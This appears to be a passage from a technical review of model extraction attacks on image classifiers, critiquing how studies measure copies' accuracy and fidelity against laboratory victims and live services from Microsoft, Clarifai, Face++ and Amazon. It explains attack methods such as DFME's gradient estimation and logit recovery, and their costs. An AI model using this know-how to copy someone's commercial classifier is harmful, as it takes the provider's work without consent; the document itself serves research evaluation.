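Neither overlap in class names nor overlap in images predicts the attack's success. The traffic-sign and retina classifiers share no class names with ImageNet, and the detector separated their images from ImageNet's almost perfectly, yet one copy has a relative accuracy of 0.97 and the other 0.75. Comparing class names can also miss an overlap, as with the hummingbirds. For example, CIFAR-10 has a class called "dog", while ImageNet has only classes for individual breeds.

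The choice of queries still matters. When Atli and colleagues sent retina scans to the other four victims, the copies reached only 3.9% to 41.9% accuracy. Even with varied photographs, a copy can be weak on classes the victim rarely predicts. The CIFAR-10 victim classified relatively few of the ImageNet queries as "horse" or "deer", and the copy's accuracy was 17 points below the victim's on horses and 11 points below on deer, compared with an average difference of about 6 points.

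Shared pre-training probably contributed more to the traffic-sign result than any overlap in classes. When Atli and colleagues attacked a five-layer traffic-sign network trained from random weights, the victim had 91.5% accuracy and the pre-trained ResNet-34 copy had 54.5%. In a similar test with a nine-layer CIFAR-10 network, the victim had 84.5% and the copy 61.4%. These victims also differed from the earlier ones in architecture and training, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of pre-training.

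Atli and colleagues trained no control model, and class overlap with ImageNet is a poor substitute for one. An attacker who knew the Caltech victim's class names could take a public ImageNet classifier and translate its answers into those names. ImageNet includes 42% of the victim's classes, so this control would be right on at most about 42% of the test images if all classes were equally frequent. The copy reached 72.2%, so it would beat this control by at least 30 points. For traffic signs, an attacker who had only ImageNet photographs and didn't know the victim's task could do little better than guess, so almost all of the copy's 94.8% would count as gain. An attacker who knew the task and could download labelled traffic signs might gain almost nothing from the same copy.

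### How often independent classifiers agree

Fidelity needs a control too, because two good classifiers agree on most images even if neither learned from the other. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) measured this agreement for 66 ImageNet classifiers of many designs, with an average accuracy of 75.6%. Two models counted as agreeing on an image if both were right or both were wrong. Across all 2,145 pairs, the average agreement was 85%, compared with 62% if the models' mistakes had been independent. All 66 models misclassified the same 4.7% of the images, some of which probably have wrong labels.

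This measure can overstate fidelity, but it also limits the values that fidelity can take. If two models have accuracies v and a and agree in this sense on a share A of the images, both are right on a share

J = (A + v + a − 1)/2.

Fidelity must be between J and A. For the ImageNet models, J is (0.85 + 0.756 + 0.756 − 1)/2, or 0.68, and A is 0.85, so average fidelity was between 68% and 85%. A copy of an ImageNet classifier with 75% fidelity may therefore agree with its victim no more than an unrelated model would.

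On CIFAR-10, the range is much narrower. Mania and colleagues compared 20 networks picked at random from an automated search for good architectures. Their average accuracy was 96.8%, and any two were, on average, both right or both wrong on 97.5% of the images, which puts their fidelity between 95.6% and 97.5%. In *Attackers Can Do Better*, the copy of the most accurate CIFAR-10 victim had a fidelity of 96.84%, within that range. Its error consistency with the victim, κ, was 0.53, compared with about 0.60 for the independent networks, calculated from their averages.

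The comparison is imperfect because the 20 networks came from a single search and were probably more alike than most pairs of models. But the attacker in *Attackers Can Do Better* had also sent the victim's own training images, so a control trained on the true labels of those images would be realistic. Such a control might have agreed with the victim just as often. A fidelity of 97% therefore isn't enough to show that the copy learned anything particular to its victim.

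Researchers can measure the gain in fidelity by testing a control on the same images as the victim and the copy, then subtracting the control's fidelity from the copy's. The gain was 1.1 points in Jagielski and colleagues' ImageNet experiment, which used top-5 answers.

### Why a small gain in accuracy can still matter

An attacker may want to reproduce the victim's exact behaviour, including its mistakes, for example to prepare adversarial images. True labels teach a model the right answers but not the victim's errors, so querying the victim could help this attacker even if it didn't improve the copy's accuracy. *Beyond Labeling Oracles* excludes fidelity from its scope, so its conclusion doesn't extend to this case. A high score for the copy alone doesn't show that the victim helped; the copy must have higher fidelity or transferability than a control.

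Other attackers have suitable images but no labels. *Beyond Labeling Oracles* estimates that annotators would charge $2,000 to $2,400 to label all 60,000 CIFAR-10 images, or about $0.04 each at the higher price. An attack that makes 20 million queries is cheaper than paying $2,400 for labels only if each query costs less than $0.00012. An attack that makes 3,000 queries breaks even at $0.80 per query.

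The second figure assumes that 3,000 images are enough for a successful copy. This is doubtful for CIFAR-10, where a copy trained on 5,000 images was still 16 points less accurate than the victim. Even so, at Orekondy and colleagues' price of $1–2 per 1,000 queries, labels from people would cost 20 to 40 times as much as labels from the victim.

The saving could be larger for medical images, which need expert annotators. *Beyond Labeling Oracles* accepts that the victim may be the cheapest source of labels for such data. A control trained on expert labels could then match the copy's accuracy, making the gain zero, even though the attacker could not have afforded to build that control. For an attacker who can't pay for labels, the right control is the best model they could make without them, and the gain over that model may be large.

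## Tests on live commercial services

Five studies from 2018 to 2023 describe attacks on image services that companies were selling at the time. The tests differ most in who trained the victim: the researchers, using a public dataset on a provider's platform, or the provider, using its own data. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Cloud-based Model with Prior Knowledge*, draw the same distinction. (The first author is not the Zhao of the 2025 survey.)

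Researchers who upload the dataset can measure the victim's accuracy on labelled images they held back. For a ready-made classifier, any accuracy the provider advertised would apply to the provider's own test images, so the researchers have to collect a test set themselves. They can't check whether the provider trained on some of the same images.

### Victims that the researchers trained on a provider's platform

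In *CloudLeak* (2020), Yu, Yang and colleagues trained four victim models on Microsoft, Google and IBM platforms. Their attacker started with a pre-trained copy and sent the victims photographs altered slightly to make the copy's predictions uncertain. Zhao and colleagues trained two victim models on Microsoft's Azure platform. Their attacker trained the copy on unlabelled images to learn which ones resemble each other, then sent the victims the images for which the copy's predictions were least certain.

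The 2020 rows below give the results of Yu and colleagues' own method at the largest budget in their main results. The 2023 rows give the best of the five methods that Zhao and colleagues compared.

| Year | Provider and task | Classes | Test images | Queries | Reported cost | Victim's accuracy | Copy's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Microsoft, traffic signs | 43 | 8,000 | 2,150 | $2.15 | 77.93% | 76.05% accuracy |
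| 2020 | Microsoft, flowers | 102 | 1,020 | 2,550 | $7.65 | 90.69% | 88.14% accuracy |
| 2020 | Google, flowers | 102 | 1,020 | 2,550 | Not given | 89.22% | 88.14% accuracy |
| 2020 | IBM, faces of known people | 83 | 830 | 3,320 | Not given | 84.94% | 83.73% accuracy |
| 2023 | Microsoft, traffic signs | 43 | 7,841 | 4,000 | $8.00 | Not given | 47.21% fidelity |
| 2023 | Microsoft, flowers | 17 | Not given | 1,500 | $3.00 | Not given | 50.00% fidelity |

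All four copies from 2020 have a relative accuracy of at least 0.97. The victims' accuracies are also known, and one victim was weak. Microsoft's platform produced a traffic-sign classifier with 77.93% accuracy, while the classifier Atli and colleagues trained on the same dataset in their laboratory reached 98.1%. The copy of Microsoft's classifier has a relative accuracy of 0.98 but misclassifies almost a quarter of the signs.

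The results of the two traffic-sign tests seem to conflict. Yu and colleagues do not report fidelity, but their two accuracies imply that it is between 54.0% and 98.1%. Even the lower limit is higher than the 47.21% that Zhao and colleagues reached with almost twice as many queries, although their attacker drew images from the victim's own training set. Yet when Zhao and colleagues ran the *CloudLeak* attack, it did worse than their own method on every service they tested.

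Starting weights may explain the conflict. Yu and colleagues started from pre-trained networks, whereas the copies in the 2023 study appear to have learned only from the attacker's images. Zhao and colleagues also gave all the attacks in their comparison the same architecture and training settings. This allows a fair comparison of ways to choose queries, but it may remove an advantage the earlier attack had in practice.

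Small differences between methods in *CloudLeak* may be due to chance. For what seems to be the same attack on the traffic-sign classifier, the paper gives both 76.05% and 74.25% after 2,150 queries, and both 66.91% and 62.75% after 1,290. Results also differed widely between two similar victims. With 2,550 random photographs, the copy of Microsoft's flower classifier reached 79.22% and the copy of Google's only 60.10%, a gap the paper does not explain.

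The costs are also approximate. The figures for Microsoft's platform work out to $1 per 1,000 queries for traffic signs and $3 for flowers, but Zhao and colleagues give $2 for both.

### The providers' own classifiers

For ready-made services, the researchers measured the "service's accuracy" in the next table on a test set they chose. The 2018 test is from *Copycat CNN* (Correia-Silva, Berriel and colleagues, 2018). "NSFW" means "not safe for work".

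| Year | Provider and task | Classes | Test set | Queries | Reported cost | Service's accuracy | Copy's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Microsoft, facial emotion | 7 | CK+ (faces) | 65,660 | $6.57 | 35.1% | 35.4% accuracy |
| 2018 | Microsoft, facial emotion | 7 | CK+ (faces) | 3,420,662 | $342.07 | 35.1% | 34.1% accuracy |
| 2020 | Face++, facial emotion | 7 | 1,010 images | 2,000 | $1.00 | 72.10% | 70.76% accuracy |
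| 2020 | Clarifai, NSFW | 2 | 1,000 images | 1,500 | $1.80 | 92.10% | 91.60% accuracy |
| 2023 | Clarifai, moderation | 5 | 5,000 images | 960 | $1.15 | Not given | 85.10% fidelity |
| 2023 | Clarifai, NSFW | 2 | 2,000 images | 1,800 | $2.16 | Not given | 95.1% fidelity |

In *Knockoff Nets*, Orekondy and colleagues attacked a commercial service as well as laboratory victim models. Their abstract reports a "reasonable knockoff" of a popular image analysis service for as little as $30. They put the price of such services at $1–2 per 1,000 queries, so $30 would buy 15,000 to 30,000 queries. The abstract doesn't name the provider or give a score, so readers can't tell from it how good the copy was.

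In the 2018 test, the attacker sent Microsoft's emotion service either pictures based on KDEF, a public collection of posed faces, or 3.4 million general photographs. Both copies came within about one point of the service's accuracy, but that accuracy was only 35.1%. Correia-Silva and colleagues averaged accuracy over the seven emotions, so always giving the same answer would score 14.3%. The service may have done badly partly because the researchers told it that the face filled the whole picture.

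The same study trained similar networks on the same KDEF pictures with labels from three sources. On the same test set, the network reached 82.5% with KDEF's own labels, 83.4% with labels from a laboratory victim that was 88.7% accurate, and 35.4% with Microsoft's labels. The pictures were therefore good enough to train an accurate classifier, and the copy's poor accuracy must have come largely from the service's answers.

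This makes it likely that the copy imitated the service, but the accuracies don't show how closely. Badly chosen labels would have lowered the copy's accuracy even if its mistakes differed from the service's. Correia-Silva and colleagues say that a perfect copy would have the same accuracy as the service because it would be right and wrong on the same images. But equal accuracy doesn't imply a close copy, since two models that are both about 35% accurate could in principle have a fidelity anywhere from zero to more than 99%.

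An attacker who only wanted an emotion classifier would have done better to train on KDEF's own labels than to query the service. The network trained on those labels is a suitable control, and the copy scored 47 points below it. The same attack looks perfect if judged by its relative accuracy of 1.01.

Yu and colleagues did not train such a control for their attacks on Face++ and Clarifai. Slides on *CloudLeak* by Jin, Yu and Ho list both as services that customers could not adapt with their own data. The attacker still had pictures with usable labels. The Face++ queries were based on KDEF, and the Clarifai queries were based on 1,500 pictures, half unsafe and half safe.

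The copy of Clarifai's filter was 0.5 points less accurate than the service, a difference of five pictures out of 1,000. Each accuracy figure has a margin of error of about ±1.7 points, so the test doesn't show which of the two was better. Training on the altered photographs worked well in this test, since a copy trained on the same number of random photographs was only 76.10% accurate.

### Scoring without known correct answers

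When researchers don't know a service's true accuracy, they can score a copy of it in two ways. They can label a test set themselves and compare the accuracies of the service and the copy, as in the 2018 and 2020 tests, or they can skip the labels and measure fidelity, as Zhao and colleagues did.

Emotion labels, like labels for unsafe pictures, reflect somebody else's definitions, and the provider's classes may not match the dataset's. Microsoft's emotion service could also return "contempt", which Correia-Silva and colleagues dropped because it appeared fewer than 60 times in more than 3.4 million answers. Amazon's emotion service has eight classes, while most datasets have seven. When a service returns a label that the dataset lacks, an accuracy test has to count it as wrong even if it describes the face well.

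Researchers may also have to decide what counts as the service's answer. Clarifai's filter returns the probability that a picture is unsafe, and Yu and colleagues say that a picture generally counts as unsafe above 0.85. In the 2023 study, the answer is the class with the higher probability. A picture with a 0.70 probability of being unsafe would count as safe under the first rule and unsafe under the second, so the two studies' scores for this service would not be strictly comparable even on the same pictures.

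Measuring fidelity avoids the disagreement over labels but requires the service's answer to every test image. Researchers need this measurement, though an attacker may not. At Clarifai's price of $1.20 per 1,000 queries, answers for the 2,000 test images in the 2023 study would cost $2.40. This is more than the $2.16 reported for the attack, which covers exactly 1,800 queries and so does not include the test.

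Fidelity also doesn't measure how accurate the service is. A copy that agreed with Microsoft's emotion service on every CK+ picture would have 100% fidelity but misclassify about two thirds of the pictures. Researchers who can get labels should therefore report the service's accuracy as well.

*Model Extraction Attacks Revisited* (Liang, Li and Pang, 2023) mislabels a relative accuracy as fidelity. It reports that *CloudLeak* reached 81% fidelity and 58% accuracy against Face++, but the 81% is the copy's accuracy divided by Face++'s (58.10/72.10), for the copy trained on random photographs. With those two accuracies, the copy's fidelity could have been anywhere from 30% to 86%.

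### What 95.1% fidelity means for a two-class filter

In the best-known result of Zhao and colleagues, a copy of Clarifai's NSFW filter reached 95.1% fidelity after 1,800 queries costing $2.16. The copy and the filter gave different answers on about 98 of the 2,000 test pictures. The margin of error from the choice of test pictures is about ±1 percentage point.

How impressive 95.1% fidelity is depends on how the service's answers divide between the two classes. A program that always answers "safe" agrees with the service on every test picture the service calls safe, and on no others. If the service's answers are evenly divided, this constant program has 50% fidelity, and the copy closes (95.1 − 50)/(100 − 50), or 90%, of the gap between that and 100%. If the service calls 90% of the pictures safe, the copy closes only 51% of the gap. If it calls 95% safe, the copy's fidelity is only 0.1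 percentage points higher than the constant program's.

Zhao and colleagues give the total number of test pictures for this service but not the number in each class, and they don't report the score for always giving the same answer. The classes seem to have been roughly balanced, because the attacker's own collection had 2,500 pictures of each class, and copies trained on randomly chosen queries had fidelities of 48.5% to 50.9%, about what a useless copy would get on a balanced set. If so, the score of 95.1% shows that the copy learned a lot about telling such pictures apart.

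The same question casts more doubt on the result for the five-class moderation service. A copy trained on only 240 random queries had 73.5% fidelity, while the two-class copy was still near 50% after 1,080, even though five classes should normally be harder than two. The moderation service may have given most of the test pictures the same answer, in which case a copy that always gave that answer might have scored almost as well. The attacker had collected equal numbers of pictures for the five classes, but the service may not have sorted them that way. The service's answers on the test set would show whether it did.

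Even on a balanced test, fidelity doesn't show which kind of mistake the copy makes. If the service called half of the 2,000 pictures unsafe and all 98 disagreements were among those, the copy would let through 9.8% of what the service blocks. If all 98 were among the pictures it called safe, the copy would block 9.8% of what the service allows. With the same error rates on a website where the service calls 1% of pictures unsafe, fidelity would be 99.9% in the first case and 90.3% in the second. The first copy would score higher, although it might be the worse filter.

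The result doesn't establish the copy's accuracy either. Clarifai's filter was 92.1% accurate in the 2020 test. If it was equally accurate on the 2023 pictures, the copy's accuracy could be anywhere from 87.2% to 97.0%, because when two-class models disagree, exactly one of them is right.

The 95.1% fidelity also doesn't measure how much the queries contributed. Two filters with 92.1% accuracy and independent mistakes would agree on about 85% of the pictures, and on more if they tended to misclassify the same ones. Zhao and colleagues had already sorted their 5,000 pictures into safe and unsafe, so they could have trained a control model on those categories. Its fidelity to Clarifai's service would have been the right baseline. The $2.16 cost leaves out the work of collecting the pictures and the computing time for training.

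### Differences between providers and over time

Liang and colleagues ran the same basic attack against several providers' emotion services. They used 80% of each of four face datasets for queries and the other 20% for testing, and trained the copies from random weights. They measured fidelity on the test images and did not report the cost in dollars.

| Dataset | Queries | Amazon | Face++ | Microsoft |
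|---|---|---|---|---|
| EXPW (faces at social events) | About 27,000 | 71.1% | 68.4% | 84.3% |
| RAFDB (varied faces from the internet) | About 12,000 | 63.5% | 66.8% | 85.0% |
| FER+ (small grey pictures) | About 3,000 | 63.2% | 64.3% | 80.4% |
| KDEF (posed, exaggerated expressions) | Similar to FER+ | 77.8% | 73.6% | Not tested |

Microsoft's service appears to be the easiest to copy, by at least 13 points on every dataset tested, but its results come from a different procedure. Microsoft had withdrawn the service before the study, so Liang and colleagues used answers that another project, HAPI, had recorded between 2020 and 2022. HAPI kept only the top class and its score, so Liang and colleagues divided the remaining probability equally among the other classes. For Amazon and Face++, they collected new answers in 2023 with scores for every class.

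The copy of Microsoft's service therefore had less information to learn from and still matched its victim's answers more often. Liang and colleagues suggest that differences in class lists, training data and image processing explain the variation between providers. Another possible explanation is that Microsoft's service gave one answer, such as "neutral", especially often. The study doesn't report how often each service gave its most common answer, so the comparison can't show which provider's classifier is easiest to imitate after accounting for this.

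A smaller experiment with Face++ and FER+ suggests why this baseline matters. The basic attack had an average fidelity of 67.79% after both 512 and 2,048 queries, which is higher than the 64.3% from the full set of queries. A copy that gives almost every face the same answer could produce this pattern, although differences in the experimental setup might also explain it.

Liang and colleagues also tested copies on datasets other than the ones they were trained on. The copy of Amazon's service trained on KDEF agreed with the service on 77.8% of KDEF's test images but only 33% to 37% of images from the other three datasets. A high score on posed faces is therefore poor evidence that a copy could replace the service for ordinary photographs. The copy trained on EXPW agreed with the service on 57% to 67% of images from the other datasets. EXPW had natural pictures and the most queries, which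 may both have helped.

The comparison over time used new copies trained on HAPI's recorded answers from different years. The images stayed the same, so differences in fidelity should come mainly from changes in the services, apart from chance variation in training. HAPI contains 1.76 million queries to services for several kinds of data, including text and speech.

Fidelity changed most for Microsoft's service on FER+, where it rose by 5.9 points between 2020 and 2021. The service's own accuracy rose by 3.0 points, and its top answer changed on about 4% of the images. On RAFDB and EXPW, fidelity rose by only 1.1 and 0.4 points, and the service changed fewer than 1% of its answers. Google's service changed about 9% of its answers on EXPW in the same period, yet fidelity fell by only 0.5 points. The remaining combinations hardly changed.

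Liang and colleagues find no clear trend and no sign that the providers had strengthened their defences. They suspect that Microsoft retrained its model in a way that suited FER+ better. That would fit the laboratory finding that a more accurate victim can be copied with higher fidelity. But recorded answers can reveal only defences that change the answers. They can't show whether a provider would have blocked an attacker's account, because no attacker was sending the queries.

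None of the five studies includes answers collected after 2023, so they do not measure the services that companies sell in 2026. The 2025 test by Zhuang and colleagues used a moderation model that anyone could download.

### How the live results compare with laboratory results

Several laboratory findings also hold on live services. More queries increase fidelity, but each one adds less than the last. Against Microsoft's service on RAFDB, fidelity rose from 68.9% with 256 queries to 81.4% with 4,096 and 84.4% with about 12,000. Hiding the exact confidence scores helps the provider only a little. Google's emotion service gives five verbal levels from "very unlikely" to "very likely" instead of numbers. When Liang and colleagues rounded the other services' scores similarly, fidelity fell by 0.5 to 2.8 points for Amazon. For Face++, it fell by at most 1.0 point and sometimes rose slightly. Orekondy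 and colleagues had also found that rounding made little difference.

Pre-training and architecture mattered less than in many laboratory tests. Pre-trained weights improved the copies of the emotion services only slightly, and four ResNet copies of different sizes differed by less than 0.6 points against Amazon and 0.2 against Face++. The attacker in these tests had thousands of relevant faces. Oliynyk and colleagues saw a similar pattern on CIFAR-10, where a small copy without pre-training almost matched a pre-trained one once the attacker had enough original images.

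The training method could matter more than the architecture. Against Amazon's service on RAFDB, an attacker using the same images and answers achieved 56.1% fidelity with stochastic gradient descent, a standard method for adjusting a network's weights, and 64.2% with AdamW, a newer method.

Results on live services differ most clearly from laboratory results for methods meant to save queries. Liang and colleagues tested three such methods on live services, then repeated the tests on their own CIFAR-10 victim model to check that their code worked. MixMatch also learns from images the attacker doesn't send, active learning selects the most informative images, and the third method sends adversarial images. The table shows fidelity after 2,048 queries, first for the basic attack and then with each method added.

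| Added method | CIFAR-10 in the laboratory | Amazon | Another provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| MixMatch | 72.0% → 79.2% | 59.7% → 62.3% (FER+) | Microsoft: 79.4% → 80.6% (RAFDB) |
| Active learning | 68.8% → 74.2% | 57.1% → 56.0% (RAFDB) | Microsoft: 79.3% → 79.2% (RAFDB) |
| Adversarial images | 66.8% → 69.8% | 45.9% → 42.9% (RAFDB) | Face++: 47.9% → 45.3% (RAFDB) |

All three methods helped in the laboratory, but only MixMatch helped consistently on the live services, where its gains were smaller. Adversarial images raised fidelity by 4.8 points against Amazon on FER+, but lowered it in the two live tests shown. This conflicts with *CloudLeak*, which found that altered photographs raised the accuracy of the Face++ copy from 58.10% to 70.76%. The two studies used different face datasets, scores and ways of altering the images. *CloudLeak* also started from a network trained to recognise faces,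 which may have been better at identifying useful changes.

The laboratory check makes a programming error less likely, but it doesn't show that the commercial setting caused the difference, because it replaced the live service with a local victim and also changed the task from emotions to animals and vehicles. Some methods may work less well for facial emotions. A better check would be to attack a local emotion classifier with the same face images, as Correia-Silva and colleagues did in 2018 for their simpler attack.

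The basic attack's results also vary between experiments by more than some of the gains. Against Amazon on RAFDB, its fidelity with 2,048 queries was 57.1% in the active-learning experiment and 45.9% in the adversarial-image experiment. On CIFAR-10, its fidelity with 512 queries was 50.4%, 47.9% or 33.9%, depending on the experiment. The laboratory figures have no margins of error, so the 3-point gain from adversarial images could be due to chance. MixMatch's gain is better supported because it appeared at every CIFAR-10 budget from 256 to 4,096 queries.

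Liang and colleagues also made adversarial images, altered to fool the copy, and counted how often the live service gave the same answer as the copy. Amazon's service matched the copy in about 16% to 23% of cases, compared with 12.5% for random guessing among eight emotions. A copy could therefore agree with the service on more than 60% of ordinary faces and still be of limited use for predicting the service's answers to altered ones.

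## How a live service differs from a laboratory victim

In the laboratory, the victim is usually a function in the same program as the attack. It accepts any array of numbers with the right dimensions, always gives the same answer to the same image, costs nothing to query and has no owner watching for attackers. A live service can differ on all of these points. Most of these differences lower the copy's score, by amounts that vary widely between attacks.

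### Image files and whole-number pixel values

Neural networks calculate with decimal numbers. Laboratory code often scales an image's colour values to a range such as −1 to 1 and lets the attacker send any number in that range. A customer of a live service instead sends an image file, and in the common formats each colour value is a whole number from 0 to 255. On a scale from −1 to 1, neighbouring whole numbers are 2/255, or about 0.0078, apart. Rounding to whole numbers erases any smaller change unless it makes the value round to a different number.

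Saving a picture as a JPEG loses more information than rounding its pixel values to whole numbers. JPEG divides the picture into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels, describes each block as a mixture of coarse and fine patterns, and rounds the strength of each pattern, usually the fine ones most. The picture looks the same afterwards, but many pixel values change slightly. PNG stores whole numbers exactly, so an attacker can avoid the compression loss if the service accepts PNG, but must still round the pixel values. The service then resizes the picture to the dimensions its model needs, which the attacker normally doesn't know.

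Rounding and compression mainly hurt attacks that compare the victim's outputs for two almost identical images. They have almost no effect on an attacker who sends photographs from the internet, because these are already files with whole-number pixel values. The same is true of pictures from an image generator once the attacker has saved them.

### How far rounding explains the failure of DFME

One such attack is DFME, which did badly in the Stealix comparison. *Data-Free Model Extraction* (Truong, Walls and colleagues, 2020) describes how the attacker trains two networks with opposite goals. The copy learns to match the victim's answers, and an image generator learns to produce images on which the copy and the victim disagree.

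To improve the generator, the attacker needs to know how the disagreement L changes when an image x changes slightly. Someone with the victim's weights could calculate this. Through an interface, the attacker estimates it by querying x and a second image, x + εu, where u is a random direction and ε = 0.001. The estimate is

d · [L(x + εu) − L(x)] / ε · u,

where d is the number of values in the image. The attack takes the step just before a function that squeezes the generator's output into the range from −1 to 1, and that function can only make the step smaller.

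If u has length 1, as the formula suggests, the step changes each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image by about 0.000014 on average. After rounding, only about six of those values would differ between the two images, each by a whole brightness step, so the attacker would be comparing the answers to a different pair of images from the intended one.

The gradient estimate can be very rough, but it has to point the right way. Truong and colleagues used only one random direction per estimate, and their copy still reached 88.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with the victim's 95.5%. When they randomly reversed the estimate half the time, the copy's accuracy never rose above 20%.

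Zhuang and colleagues reran DFME with 2 million queries per class, which for CIFAR-10 gives the same 20 million total as the original experiment. They first kept the original conditions, then rounded the images, and finally restricted the victim to hard labels.

| Conditions | EuroSAT | PASCAL VOC | CIFAR-10 | DomainNet (10 classes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence scores, unrounded images | 19.0% | 6.6% | 87.4% | 83.0% |
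| Confidence scores, rounded images | 10.2% | 6.6% | 76.4% | 72.0% |
| Hard labels, rounded images | 11.1% | 6.6% | 23.7% | 18.5% |

The first CIFAR-10 result is close to the original 88.1%, so the rerun seems to be a fair reproduction. The copy then loses 63.7 points, of which 11.0 (about a sixth) are due to rounding and 52.7 to hard labels. The split is almost the same on DomainNet.

The split between the effects of rounding and hard labels depends on the order in which the two changes are made, and Zhuang and colleagues did not test hard labels with unrounded images. A hard label almost never changes when an image moves by a step as small as εu, so L(x + εu) and L(x) would usually be equal and the generator would learn nothing. DFME would therefore probably have failed in that test too, and adding rounding afterward would have appeared to have almost no effect.

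Zhuang and colleagues attribute DFME's near-random scores on EuroSAT and PASCAL VOC to its reliance on small changes that rounding removes. Their results don't support this for PASCAL VOC, where the score was 6.6% before any rounding. On EuroSAT, the copy had 19.0% accuracy even under the original conditions. They also suggest that the larger images in PASCAL VOC may explain the failure there, and this explanation seems more likely.

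For a live service that returns full confidence scores, 76.4% is a better guide to DFME's performance than the original 88.1% or the 23.7%. It may still be too high, since the rerun rounded the images but did not compress them. Data-free attacks can also do better than 23.7% with hard labels. In the laboratory, Sanyal and colleagues reached 84.5% on CIFAR-10 with an attack designed for such labels. An attacker could also make DFME's step large enough that rounding would not erase it, though the estimate would be cruder. Zhuang and colleagues do not report testing this.

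### The same mistake in research on adversarial images

Wu, Rowlands and Wahlström (2022), in *Do Not Overestimate Black-box Attacks*, found similar problems in a different kind of attack, in which the attacker repeatedly alters one image and queries the victim until it gives a wrong answer, without training a copy. Several widely used versions had looked more effective than they were because researchers changed the numbers that enter the network, after the image had been encoded and resized. One version, the Bandits Attack, sent pixel values below 0 or above 255, which no image file can contain.

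Wu and colleagues tested three attacks on 1,000 photographs, one from each ImageNet class, with at most 1,000 queries per photograph. They ran each attack against a local model and against an interface that accepted only encoded images. The weakest attack, SimBA, succeeded about 5% of the time against both. The other two, Square Attack and Bandits, succeeded much less often against the interface than against the local model.

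Resizing explains part of the drop. An attacker who doesn't know the model's input size has to search the full-size photograph, which has many more pixels than the model's input. The service skips some of those pixels when it shrinks the photograph, so changing them has no effect on the answer. As a result, Bandits, which estimates the effect of small changes much as DFME does, often measures no effect.

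These experiments appear to have used DeepAPI, a service that Wu and colleagues built around public models. They mainly varied how images were handled, so their results are good evidence about that, but not about any company's classifier. The results also can't show how much effectiveness an imitation attack would lose.

In a transferability test, if the program passes the altered pixel values straight to the victim, the score may depend on changes that an image file would lose. Saving each picture in a format the service accepts and reloading it before the test would prevent this with little extra work.

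### Unknown training data

A researcher who attacks a laboratory victim knows which dataset trained it and can choose query images accordingly. Truong and colleagues measured how much this choice matters by sending different public datasets to their CIFAR-10 victim. The copy reached 93.5% accuracy with CIFAR-100 pictures. The best result was 66.6% with house numbers from SVHN and 37.2% with handwritten digits from MNIST.

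CIFAR-100 worked so well as a source of query images partly because it and CIFAR-10 come from the same larger collection of small pictures. There may be no public dataset so closely related to a live provider's training images, or the attacker may not recognise it. Laboratory scores obtained with closely related query images are therefore probably higher than an attacker would get against a ready-made service.

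The difference matters less for easy tasks. Truong and colleagues sent only random noise to a victim that recognised house numbers, and obtained a copy with more than 84% accuracy.

### Label lists, missing scores and thresholds

A laboratory classifier assigns each image one class from a list the researchers know. Many commercial image services instead return several labels for each image, such as "dog", "grass" and "sky", from a list that may contain thousands. The attacker discovers these labels only as the service returns them, and the copy can't learn a label that never appears.

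Training also has to change. The probabilities in a one-class answer add up to 1, but a picture can be certain to show both a dog and grass. The usual solution is to treat each label as a separate yes-or-no question and minimise

−Σ [t_k log p_k + (1 − t_k) log(1 − p_k)],

where t_k is the service's score for label k and p_k is the copy's. If the service reports only labels with scores above a threshold, the attacker has to guess t_k for all the others. Setting it to zero is simple, but it teaches the copy that a label just below the threshold was as unlikely as one with no chance at all.

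These answers don't fit the definition of fidelity used so far, which compares one class with one class. Suppose the service returns "dog, grass, sky" and the copy returns "dog, grass, tree". The two agree if researchers compare only the first label, but disagree if the lists must be identical. A third option is to divide the number of shared labels by the number of distinct labels across both lists, which here gives 2/4, or 0.5. *HAPI* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2022) uses this formula to compare a service's labels with the correct ones, and researchers could also use it to compare a service with its copy.

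How researchers handle a service's open list of labels can raise or lower the copy's score. Reducing the list to a few classes makes the copy's task easier and raises its score, but the score then measures how well the copy imitates the researchers' simplified version of the service.

Missing confidence scores hurt some attacks much more than others. Orekondy and colleagues' attack worked nearly as well when the victim returned only the five highest of 256 probabilities or rounded the probabilities to two decimals. DFME depends on the full list because its copy learns from logits, the raw values behind the probabilities. The attacker recovers them by taking the logarithm of each probability and subtracting the average of all the logarithms. For example, probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01 give 2.27, −0.04 and −2.23.

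The method works because the average of the true logits is close to zero in the networks that Truong and colleagues examined. Leaving out the subtraction reduced the accuracy of their CIFAR-10 copy from 88.1% to 73.2%. If a service omits some classes or rounds a small probability to 0.00, the attacker can't calculate all the logarithms, since the logarithm of zero is undefined, and has to guess the missing values. Truong and colleagues did not test how much this would reduce the copy's accuracy.

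### Services that change

A laboratory victim stays the same until the researchers replace it. Chen and colleagues built HAPI to find out how much commercial services change. They sent the services the same images, recordings and texts on different dates between 2020 and 2022. Performance changed in more than 60% of the 63 combinations of service and dataset, sometimes for the worse.

The changes were largest for services that label objects in photographs. On COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with 80 kinds of object, the accuracy of a service called Everypixel fell by more than 20% between October 2020 and February 2022, while Google's rose by about 1%. As a result, Everypixel, which had been more accurate than Google's service, became less accurate than it. Google's accuracy fell by 1% on PASCAL VOC and rose by 3.7% on another collection of photographs.

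The services' answers changed more than their accuracies. Everypixel gave the same answer in both years for fewer than 30% of the COCO pictures. This may overstate the change, because one added or missing label could make two lists of labels different. Services that recognise facial emotions were much more stable.

If a service changes its answers on a share q of the test images, a copy's fidelity to the service can rise or fall by at most q, because their agreement can change only on those images. A copy that matched the old service perfectly would have a fidelity of exactly 1 − q to the new one. A perfect copy of Everypixel's 2020 service would therefore have matched the 2022 service on fewer than 30% of the COCO pictures, if both comparisons require identical answers.

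When a service improves, an old copy also falls behind in accuracy, and the attacker has to pay for new queries to catch up. An update during an attack harms the copy further because it then learns from two different victims. Both effects lower the score, unless an update happens to make the service easier to imitate, as may have happened with Microsoft's emotion service between 2020 and 2021.

The larger problem for researchers is that nobody can repeat an old live test exactly. The provider may have updated the model or withdrawn it, as Microsoft did with its emotion service. A published score describes the service as it was on the dates of the queries, so papers should include those dates and, where possible, the service's answers.

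Researchers can train and test copies on the answers recorded in HAPI without paying for queries, but only for images in the collection. An attack that generates its own images, or alters photographs in response to earlier answers, still has to query a live service.

### What the queries cost

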